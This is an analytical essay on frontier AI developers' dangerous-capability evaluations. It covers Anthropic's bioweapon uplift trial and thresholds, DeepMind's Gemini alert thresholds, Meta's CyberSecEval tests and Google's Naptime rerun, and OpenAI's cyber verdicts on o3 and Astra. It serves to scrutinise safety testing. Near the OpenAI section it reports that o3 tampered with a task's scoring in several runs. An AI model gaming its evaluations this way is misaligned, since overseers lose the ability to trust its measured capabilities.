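The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as having run a human uplift trial. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic recruited participants through two outside companies and put them in groups of 8 to 10. Each participant had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Dividing each model group's score by the control group's gives the uplift factors of 1.70× and 2.53×. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

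Anthropic had published its thresholds of 2.8× and 5× in February, so outsiders could see the criteria for the Claude 4 models in advance. The thresholds came from an analysis of how much real-world help would be dangerous. Carrying out a plan is much harder than writing one because it also requires materials, practical skill and persistence. Anthropic therefore argued that applying similar thresholds to a written exercise was conservative.

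Ho and Berg could not tell where the thresholds came from, and they pointed out that the upper one, a 5× uplift, might be impossible to reach. The control group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. If scores cannot exceed 100%, even perfect plans would yield an uplift of only 4×, and no model could reach the level that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. Ho and Berg allowed that scores might go above 100%, since Anthropic did not give the range. In the real world, a fivefold uplift is possible because a novice's chance of success can start low and rise, for example, from 1% to 5%. Anthropic's argument that it was being conservative therefore fails for the upper threshold.

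Anthropic gave an alternative to the 5× threshold, but changed its wording. In February, it had "pre-registered" an average score of 80% in the group with the model as a sign of ASL-3 capability. By May, the alternative had become a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this still means an average score of 80%, the group with the model could reach it. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points over the control group, which scored 25%, the group with the model would need to score 105%.

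The lower threshold is more useful because a capable model could plausibly reach it. With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8× corresponds to an average of 70%. Critics can still object that a model that raises novices' scores from 25% to 63% has already helped them significantly. Anthropic acknowledged that it is uncertain how much such help would matter outside the exercise, and relied on a probabilistic model to translate uplift in a test into real-world uplift.

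Opus 4's 2.53× uplift was below the 2.8× threshold, so a strict reading would have put its risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic instead decided that the result was "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. That was the right reading with groups this small. Opus 4 would have reached 2.8× if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, whereas Sonnet 4 would have needed a control average of only 15%.

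Changes in the grading are another reason for caution. In February, Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1× for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the figure fell to 1.53× after Deloitte updated the rubric, while the 2.8× threshold stayed the same. If the old rubric would have raised the Claude 4 models' scores in the same proportion, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5×, above the threshold, and Sonnet 4 about 2.3×, still below it. The new rubric may be better, and nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted it in order to lower the scores. But a threshold fixed in advance constrains a verdict much less if the scoring can still change.

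### Clearing Sonnet 4

Anthropic argued that it had not shown Opus 4 to be dangerous but could no longer show that the model was safe. Deloitte's specialists found substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, and several outside testers said Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. It used tools better and did much better on the virology tasks. But its knowledge of weapons was mixed, it still performed poorly in other key parts of the process, and it made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic therefore called the ASL-3 safeguards "precautionary" and "provisional", and left open that further tests might show whether the model had crossed the threshold.

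Perrigo, in the TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called this the first real test of the company's policy, under which it had pledged in 2023 not to release certain models until it could contain their risks. Anthropic had reported in its February card that there was a "substantial probability" its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and that it was already preparing them. This forecast counts in Anthropic's favor, but less than a correct forecast of a test score would, because Anthropic also decided whether the next model needed those safeguards.

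Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 had improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but too little to matter. Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Sonnet 4 also helped novices less than Opus 4 did in the uplift trial, although Anthropic had used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the verdict.

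Stein-Perlman correctly objected that being less capable than Opus 4 does not mean that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous capabilities. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that Opus 4 is above the threshold. If Sonnet 4 is weaker in every relevant way, its chance can't be higher than 40%, but it could be 35% or 2%. A somewhat weaker model is probably below the threshold if Opus 4 is only just above it, but both models may be dangerous if Opus 4 is far above it. Anthropic did not know where Opus 4 stood relative to the threshold, so the comparison alone could offer little reassurance.

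The similarity to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a better argument if the February verdict was correct. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds on the virology tasks, and had begun to match or beat humans on several automated tests. Anthropic cleared it mainly because its uplift was limited, every plan produced in the trial had critical failures, and the specialists found errors that would have prevented success. Those are sensible grounds, but clearing each model by comparison with the last carries the same risk as OpenAI's series of small gains. Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling effect" when discussing its tests for ASL-4.

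The numerical thresholds do little to explain why the two Claude 4 models received different verdicts. Both were below 2.8× in the uplift trial and above the experts' average on SecureBio's test. They had the same score on the weapons knowledge questions, and neither reached the threshold on LAB-Bench or the DNA screening test. A threshold separated them on only one of the two virology tasks, where Opus 4 scored above 80% and Sonnet 4 scored below it. The rest of the difference came from the specialists' reports and Anthropic's judgment of how close was too close.

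A commenter on *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* defended Anthropic's high thresholds because current tests don't measure the long-term memory and continuous learning that practical work requires. But the commenter could not see why Anthropic considered one model potentially dangerous and the other not if the tests measure so little of their real capability. One possible answer is that Anthropic did not rely on the automated tests alone. Deloitte's specialists gave different answers for the two models when asked directly whether each would increase risk without stronger safeguards.

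The best numerical evidence for clearing Sonnet 4 is its uplift of 1.70×, which is well below a threshold Anthropic had published three months earlier and does not depend on any comparison with Opus 4. Anthropic could have strengthened this evidence by repeating the trial with the released version before announcing the verdict. The evidence as a whole suggests that Sonnet 4 was less dangerous than Opus 4 and probably close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it better supports the conclusion that Sonnet 4 was probably below ASL-3 than the conclusion that ASL-3 had been ruled out.

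### From ASL-4 to CB-2

Anthropic was confident that neither Claude 4 model had reached ASL-4, but its tests for that level had less definite thresholds. SecureBio expected human experts to score about 10% on a set of questions about unusual biology. Opus 4 averaged 45%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41% and Sonnet 4 37%. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear what score should count as passing, and took the lack of a large improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet as weak evidence that the newer models were below ASL-4.

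The models scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks. Anthropic found that models could score very well on some of the tasks by looking up or remembering published results instead of doing the analysis. It discounted such scores because it was testing for work on new pathogens. Anthropic gave this explanation after the scores came in, but it can test the explanation by fixing the tasks so that published results no longer give away the answers, which it planned to do.

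In 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy and began stating its verdicts in terms of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, which is much like the old ASL-3 threshold, concerns whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. CB-2 concerns whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a new weapon. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic concluded this model had probably crossed CB-1. Anthropic also put less weight than before on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, which involved judgment calls because the model saturated many of the concrete tests.

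By September 2026, Anthropic was treating several models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as having reached CB-1, but had concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model is unlikely to have crossed CB-2. The reviewers found that the verdict depends mostly on experts who worked with the model and judged that it lacked strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed its help with chemical weapons.

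The experts could have returned an unfavorable result by reporting that the model did supply what a specialist would. But the review doesn't specify what rating, or how many experts in agreement, would have established CB-2. If two of the three chemical weapons experts had been alarmed and one had not, outsiders could not have predicted the verdict.

The reviewers also questioned one of the automated tests, a sequence-design task. They estimated that human participants had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model, so the model's score may understate its ability. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to review for other risks, such as autonomous behavior. They proposed that an outside assessor see all the private data behind the verdict, ask follow-up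 questions and publish its own conclusions, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's recent risk reports.

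## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds for Gemini

Google DeepMind checks its Gemini models against two levels. The higher one is a capability threshold that DeepMind calls the Critical Capability Level. A model that reaches it may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless DeepMind adds protections. The lower one is the alert threshold, a level of test performance that a model should reach well before it reaches the Critical Capability Level.

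Every main Gemini model from 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity, and DeepMind judged each to be below the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. How much weight these verdicts deserve depends on what DeepMind examined after each alert and whether it had planned to examine it.

### The case for an early alert

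Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds "significantly below" the critical levels because a model can improve between one round of tests and the next, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). If a model stays under the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next round will reach the critical level. This assumption holds only if capabilities grow fairly smoothly, so DeepMind also runs extra tests when it sees an exceptional jump. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the same family of models, says only that a model is "unlikely" to reach the critical level before the next round.

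An early alert also gives the company time to build protections such as filters and monitoring. A developer that starts building them only once its model is dangerous must either delay the release or go ahead without them. After Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cybersecurity alert, DeepMind began testing more often and sped up its work on protections.

Many harmless models will reach a threshold set this low, causing false alarms. An alert threshold therefore works like a rule-out test. A score below it is good grounds for a favorable verdict if the elicitation was adequate, but after an alert the verdict has to rest on other evidence.

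DeepMind expects some models to fall between the two levels, so it can report an alert and a favorable verdict together without contradicting itself.

### Gemini's cybersecurity scores

DeepMind's main cybersecurity test has about 50 capture-the-flag challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Twelve are "hard", meaning at the level of an experienced professional. A model solves a challenge if at least one of its many attempts succeeds. The critical level at issue is Cyber Uplift Level 1. As defined in the 2.5 reports, a model reaches this level if it cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with using the AI tools of 2024.

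| Model | Hard challenges solved | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 version | 4 of 12 | reached | not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 version | 6 of 12 | reached | not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | 4 of 12, after DeepMind made a few challenges harder | reached | not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 of 12, and 0 of 13 in a new set | reached | not reached |
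| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | no details given | reached | not reached |

DeepMind judged the same Gemini 2.5 Pro scores to be high enough for an alert but too low for the critical level, and it described no second test. In the spring, it explained that the model struggled with "most" of the hard challenges, which it called representative of real-world scenarios. When a later version solved six of the twelve hard challenges, DeepMind wrote that the model struggled with "many" of them.

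A developer can legitimately use one test for two levels if it fixed both cutoffs beforehand, but DeepMind published neither cutoff. Readers can infer only that the March version's results were enough to trigger an alert. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman thought DeepMind's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest its models were not dangerous, although he too objected to the missing thresholds.

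By November, the spring explanation no longer applied, because Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds a second set of 13 challenges that simulate complete attacks, in which a model might have to scout a network, exploit a weakness, map the machines behind it and then exploit another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13, and DeepMind wrote that these preliminary results "confirm" that the model was below the critical level.

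### Whether DeepMind planned the harder test

Using the harder challenges was ordinary screening if DeepMind had planned them as the next stage after an alert, but if it went looking for a test the model would fail, it was explaining away the model's score of 11 out of 12.

Google DeepMind's account suggests that it planned the second set in advance. DeepMind says it expected the first set to become inadequate soon, so it developed the second with the same outside company. The new set also covers all seven attack patterns from a framework that DeepMind researchers had published in March 2025. Simulated attacks with several stages take time to build, so the work probably began before the final scores came in.

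DeepMind also made two choices that a company trying to keep the score down would not have made. Gemini 3 Pro had solved two of the 11 challenges through unintended shortcuts, and DeepMind could have excluded them and reported nine. Instead, its experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them. DeepMind also gave the model extra tools, including web search, although this made comparison with earlier models harder.

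The harder test looks like ordinary, planned screening, but DeepMind may have decided how to interpret the result only after seeing it. DeepMind had not mentioned the second set in the cybersecurity sections of its reports on 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, and it gave no pass mark when it published the result. Readers don't know whether solving two of the 13 challenges would have changed the verdict, or whether it would have taken ten.

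Failing this test also probably cannot rule out the critical level, which concerns help to human attackers. *Gemini 2.5* explains that poor scores on its older hacking challenges could rule out full automation but not Cyber Uplift Level 1, since the model could still speed people up in phases of an attack that the challenges left out. The new set covers more phases, but it has a similar weakness if it records only whether the model finished the whole attack alone. Gemini 3 Pro could do most of the individual bottleneck tasks in the first set, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. A criminal could give it those tasks and connect the stages himself. Barnett and Thiergart require a rule-out test to measure an ability that a model must have to be dangerous, and a model can be dangerous in this way without being able to complete an attack alone.

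DeepMind could reply that most of the cost of an attack lies in connecting its stages. It could check this using its own study of more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the past 15 years, for which it asked specialists what each phase had cost and how far AI could reduce that cost. DeepMind used these estimates to interpret the test results, but it did not publish an estimate of how much Gemini 3 Pro reduces the cost of an attack, which is the figure that would connect the scores to the verdict.

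The second set is also small. If the challenges were independent, a model that solves one in five such challenges would have about a 5.5% chance of solving none of the 13, and a model that solves one in ten would have a 25% chance. The result is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not complete a large share of such attacks, but it only weakly supports the claim that the model could not complete any.

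DeepMind also changed the definition of the critical level between the two verdicts. Under the framework it adopted in September 2025, a model reaches Cyber Uplift Level 1 if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". DeepMind considers this approach closer to real-world harm. But a cost estimate could have refuted a claim that a model was below the earlier threshold of a tenfold cost reduction, and the new definition has no number that outsiders could use for such a check.

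DeepMind hoped to report more about the second set later. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents, reports another cybersecurity alert and another favorable verdict in its summary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that DeepMind's own card gave only a quick summary of these tests.

### Biology and "consistently or completely"

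In the Gemini 2.5 reports, a model reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gave a poorly resourced attacker significant help that substantially increased the ability to cause mass casualties. DeepMind judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be below that level because it did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages".

Stein-Perlman objected that DeepMind shared results from only six multiple-choice tests, without human scores. One was an early version of SecureBio's virology test, three came from LAB-Bench, and two from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of questions on hazardous knowledge. Readers could not tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

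The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is more favorable, and credits DeepMind's biology and chemistry reporting with "AI (& human) baselines". But DeepMind's own account of the six tests compares Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and it beat all of them. Readers could find some human scores elsewhere, such as FutureHouse's for ProtocolQA, but they still would not know how DeepMind interpreted the comparison.

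DeepMind treats the knowledge tested by the quizzes as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, so only low scores are informative. Its experts also graded answers to open-ended questions, and an outside team acting as attackers found the model's instructions too broad to enable them. DeepMind published no ratings from either exercise, so readers have only the phrase "consistently or completely" to rely on. That standard appears stricter than the definition. A model that got an attacker past one stage he could not manage alone might substantially increase his chances of success without helping much with the other stages.

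Two months after Stein-Perlman's review, DeepMind reached a different verdict on similar findings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) again reported that the model's open-ended answers did not "consistently or completely" get an attacker through all the bottlenecks. But DeepMind had also asked 15 experts, seven of them from outside the company, to try specific attack scenarios and estimate how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success. The experts thought it helped substantially with some parts of the process compared with searching the web. Mainly for this reason, DeepMind decided that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold. It released the model with additional protections because it could not rule out the critical level.

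This was a good use of an alert. Deep Think was more capable than 2.5 Pro, so the two verdicts do not contradict each other. Still, the sentence that had supported a favorable verdict on 2.5 Pro was also true of Deep Think, which DeepMind could not clear. DeepMind had not described a comparable internal expert exercise for 2.5 Pro.

In November, Google DeepMind reported that "subsequent analysis confirmed" that Deep Think had been below the critical level. It did not describe the analysis or say whether the analysis used the old definition or the new one. It also reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not even reached the alert threshold, under a framework it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Yet Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on the Cloning Scenarios test and showed no significant change on SecureBio's virology test.

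This comes closer to explaining away than anything in the cybersecurity reports. One model reached an alert threshold, DeepMind changed the framework, and a newer model with similar or better scores on these tests did not reach the threshold under the new framework. DeepMind may have had good reasons for the change. The new definition is wider in one respect, because it includes attackers with medium resources, and DeepMind kept its protections in place as a precaution. But readers cannot tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old threshold.

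The Gemini 3 Pro report adds better baselines. Experts compared the model's answers with what an attacker could find on the internet alone, and concluded that the model mostly saved time. Outside testers found that it gave users with less training little help and sometimes hindered them. DeepMind also considered preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial with novices, but did not report the figures. This evidence bears more directly on the definition than a quiz does, but DeepMind did not say how much help would have changed the verdict.

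### What an alert contributes

If an alert only required DeepMind to review the model again, and that review could not end in an unfavorable finding, the alert would add nothing to the verdict. The public would still learn from it that the model had reached a level DeepMind considered worth a warning.

In practice, Gemini's alerts have also led to protections. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, which applied when Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the first alert, makes protections central to most responses to one. DeepMind released both Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro with such protections, although it had not concluded that either was at a critical level. Someone worried about misuse may care more about these protections than about the verdict.

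How early the warning comes depends on where DeepMind puts the threshold. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's best solutions scored between 50% and 125% of the best human ones after DeepMind rescored the test to allow several attempts. These scores caused no alert because *Gemini 2.5* gives a threshold above human performance. DeepMind justifies this by saying that the tasks are unusually easy for AI because they are short and need little context. That is plausible, but a warning that comes only after a model has overtaken human experts may not be early. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a model reached the alert threshold even though it failed eight of the 12 hard challenges.

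Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical levels and call for their own proportionate protections. A model below the critical level in biology could now still receive an unfavorable verdict at the tracked level. DeepMind has not set a tracked level for cybersecurity, where its models have reached the alert threshold most often.

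The 2026 framework also allows DeepMind to respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold, if it judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Some adjustment is reasonable, because an alert that every harmless model sets off is useless. But if DeepMind raised the threshold after each favorable verdict, a score below it would become weaker evidence that a model is safe. Outsiders could not tell that this was happening, because DeepMind has not published the cybersecurity threshold.

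## Low scores that later testing overturned

A low score can mislead even if the threshold is sensible and stays fixed, because the elicitation may have been poor. Other researchers can check for this by giving the same model the same tasks under better conditions. In June 2024, two Google researchers did this with tests that Meta, the developer of the Llama models, had published two months earlier.

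### Meta's tests and Project Naptime

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes software that generates small faulty programs, about 100 lines each. A model reads a program and has to supply an input that exploits the fault. Because the programs are new, the model cannot have memorized the answers. Each program comes with a hidden working solution, so Meta knew every challenge was solvable.

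Scores run from 0 to 1. On one set of challenges involving a common type of memory error, most models scored 0 and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues concluded from the overall results that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

Glazunov and Brand (2024), who work at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown security flaws, thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically hard by requiring the model to answer immediately, in a fixed format, without writing out any reasoning. Their system, Naptime, lets a model work much as a human researcher would, by trying an idea, watching what the program does and trying again. The model can reason at length, look through the code, do calculations and observe the program as it runs, taking up to 16 steps per attempt. Naptime also checks automatically whether an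 answer works, so a model can make several attempts and keep any that succeeds.

Glazunov and Brand first reran Meta's prompt and got similarly low scores. They then compared it with Naptime on the same challenges:

| Model | Meta's prompt, one attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
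| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo reached a score of 1.00 in ten attempts. Extra attempts without Naptime helped much less and produced only partial solutions. Most of the improvement therefore came from Naptime letting the model reason and use tools.

Meta's prompt also hid differences between models. All four scored between 0.00 and 0.02 on a single attempt with that prompt, but with Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.04. A developer who used Meta's prompt to compare a new model with an old one could have missed a large jump in ability. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts also rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added a single sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

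On a second set, with more advanced memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76. Part of the rise came from an easy solution that Meta had unintentionally left in some of the programs. This gave Glazunov and Brand a good reason to discount their own high score, and they tested that reason before relying on it. They removed the easy solution and ran everything again, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.12 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 with Naptime.

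### A true verdict and a bad inference

Glazunov and Brand did not conclude that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. They thought models still needed substantial progress before making a meaningful difference to researchers' daily work. Their challenges always contain a fault, and it is clear where the model should send its input, whereas much of real security research consists of finding the right place to look in a large system.

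In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman agrees that the model did not have dangerous capabilities, but he calls Meta's reasoning from its tests "totally wrong". A bad inference matters even when the verdict is true, because the developer is likely to use it again. If a later model were dangerous, the same prompt might produce the same low score.

Suppose that under Meta's prompt 99% of harmless models and 90% of dangerous ones would score low. These numbers are invented, but they fit a test that even capable models fail. A low score would then reduce a reader's probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 18.5%. The test was more informative than this if a dangerous model would have been strong enough to answer correctly without tools, but Meta had not shown that it would be.

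Bhatt and colleagues had also written in advance what a high score would mean. They chose these challenges because models that could reliably solve them would have made "a significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities". Two months later GPT-4 Turbo reliably solved one set, and neither Google's researchers nor Meta called it a breakthrough. By July this perfect score had not counted as a warning, although low scores had counted as reassurance in April. GPT-4 Turbo did not fully meet the condition, since Glazunov and Brand had retested only two of Meta's categories and it reliably solved only one. Still, their objections suggest that Meta's criterion was wrong, because the challenges were too artificial for solving them to show a breakthrough.

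That July, Meta tested its own Llama 3 405B in much the same way. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that Naptime had shown the value of tools, but they again gave the model a single prompt for each challenge and left tools for future work. Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22%, which they considered incremental progress. Since GPT-4 Turbo had done much better with tools, this result was a reason to test Llama with tools too, especially as anyone would be able to download the model and build tools around it.

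*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main report on these models, adds that Llama 3 did not outperform common non-AI tools on the April challenges. This comparison is also of limited use, because an attacker can use both the model and the tools.

Meta had some better evidence. Wan and colleagues asked 62 employees, half of them security experts, to attempt one simulated attack without Llama and then a similar one with it. Novices completed 22% more phases with Llama, and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Individual results varied so much that the experiment could have detected only a large effect, so it provides little evidence against a moderate one. The order could also have biased the result either way, because participants had already practiced when they started using Llama, but some were running short of time.

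In 85 further runs, Llama models tried to attack a simulated target on their own, and every attempt to exploit a flaw failed. Wan and colleagues warned that skilled attackers who put more work into prompts and tools might do better. Even so, these runs resemble a real attack much more closely than the 100-line programs do, and they make Meta's verdict more plausible.

### Different scores for similar tests

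Stein-Perlman gives two shorter examples, both from tests of AI research. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, where METR had reported 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic scored the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 0.24. The difference between Anthropic's and METR's scores for Claude 3.6 Sonnet was therefore ten times as large as the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

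Anthropic cautioned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. If the two organizations used different time limits or scoring, for example, the gap would not prove that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. Stein-Perlman assumes it was worse, but he allows that there may have been a fine reason and asks Anthropic to explain. The small gain from one Claude model to the next is also hard to interpret, because the Naptime results show that weak elicitation can make models of unequal ability look similar.

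In his other example, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its AI research test, counting one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. Extra attempts can make that much difference on a simple pass-or-fail task, where a model that succeeds 15% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. This is only an illustration, because DeepMind's score is not a success rate.

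Whether several attempts should count depends on whether the user can recognize a good one. In one RE-Bench task, the model has to make a computation run faster, and anyone can time the results and keep the fastest. A novice with ten conflicting answers about a failed biology experiment can't easily tell which is right. Anthropic once planned to pass a model on a research task if it succeeded in one of ten tries, reasoning that developers could probably improve such a model easily. That argument applies even when users can't pick out the right answer.

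A drawback of keeping the best score is that it may come from cheating. OpenAI's system card for o3 reports that METR found the model had tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs of the speed task. METR counted those runs as zero.

### OpenAI's verdict on o3

OpenAI gave o3 much better test conditions than Meta had given Llama. For its April 2025 cybersecurity verdict, o3 worked on a computer with standard security tools and had 12 attempts at each of more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges. It solved 89% of those at high-school level, 68% at college level and 59% at professional level. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below the High threshold, partly because it could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional level.

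OpenAI wrote that it compares these scores with thresholds from its framework, but it gave no figures for the thresholds, so readers can't tell how far 59% fell short. Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI's deep research model had solved 70% of professional challenges without the internet. If the challenges were the same, 70% was not enough for High either.

OpenAI described these scores, like those from its other tests, as likely lower bounds, which weakens the argument for the verdict. If 59% is the least that o3 can do, the score is reassuring only if the threshold is far enough above that to allow for better elicitation.

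The results from two simulated networks gave OpenAI a better argument. The larger network imitated a small online retailer, and OpenAI had designed the other to be easier. No model OpenAI tested, including o3, could complete an attack on either network, even with hints. But o3 usually succeeded when OpenAI gave it part of the solution as code, which showed that the equipment worked and that o3 could carry out the necessary steps. Meta's hidden solutions had shown only that each challenge had an answer, not whether a capable model could reach it under Meta's conditions.

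OpenAI's check still does not show that a dangerous model would have succeeded without the code. The number of trials also limits what the result can show, as in Kaur's calculation for clean safety tests. OpenAI ran the retailer scenario 30 times in each configuration. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has about a 21% chance of failing all 30, and a real attacker could make far more attempts.

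An outside company, Pattern Labs, supported OpenAI's verdict. In its tests, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI may well have been right, and nobody has since shown that o3 was High, but the published 59% adds little support for the verdict.

### From High to Critical

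OpenAI later replaced its capture-the-flag challenges with a harder set, much as Google DeepMind added harder challenges when Gemini kept setting off its cybersecurity alerts. The new set gave later OpenAI models room to improve, but their scores are not directly comparable with o3's 59%.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, with GPT-5.3-Codex. A month later, it did the same for a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). OpenAI introduced the second verdict by referring to the first, not to a score threshold that GPT-5.4 had crossed. It also wrote that it was "treating" both models as High, the same wording it uses in its precautionary verdicts on biology.

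OpenAI moved faster and gave more detail when it assessed Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

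On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. The company cited three kinds of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws.
- On an internal test built from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, it did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
- In assessments led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

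OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data might have contained answers to the first test, so it built the second to check whether Astra still did well on newer flaws. Astra did. OpenAI could have dismissed the perfect score on the first test as contaminated and left the verdict alone.

OpenAI did not state what score on any of these tests would separate Critical from High. It needed such a score less than in April 2025, because the experts' findings come close to the capability in the definition. OpenAI still had to use judgment, since one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, and this time it reached an unfavorable verdict. It kept that verdict in Astra's system card, whose change log lists no revision of it through 29 September.

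A developer looking for reassurance could have used the failures in an outside test to support a more favorable reading. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any challenge in Elite, the most difficult category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

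OpenAI was right not to discount the model's success in its own tests because of a failure in Irregular's, since a single genuine success shows that the model can do the task under some conditions. The two findings may not conflict, because the companies could have used different targets and different standards for what counts as hardened.

Irregular's results also suggest that its difficulty levels, which it predicted before testing, may be unreliable. Astra solved 30% of the Medium challenges but 39% of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved about the same share of Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, between 14% and 17%. If the levels don't match how hard the challenges are for models, failing the Elite challenges is weaker evidence of a model's limits than the name suggests.

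### When a low score reassures

A low score is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have scored high under the same elicitation. Meta had no good reason to believe this about its single-prompt tests. OpenAI had better reason to believe it about the simulated networks on which it tested o3, but it had no dangerous model to test on them.

OpenAI could now partly find out by running Astra on the networks where o3 failed, with the same tools and number of attempts. If Astra also failed, o3's failure would provide almost no reassurance, because even a Critical model would fail the test. If Astra succeeded, that would not show that a model just above the High threshold would succeed too, because Astra is far more capable than High requires. To learn that, OpenAI would need a model it knew to be only slightly above High, and so far it has said only that it treats models such as GPT-5.3-Codex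 as if they were.

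## Verdicts on automated AI research in 2026

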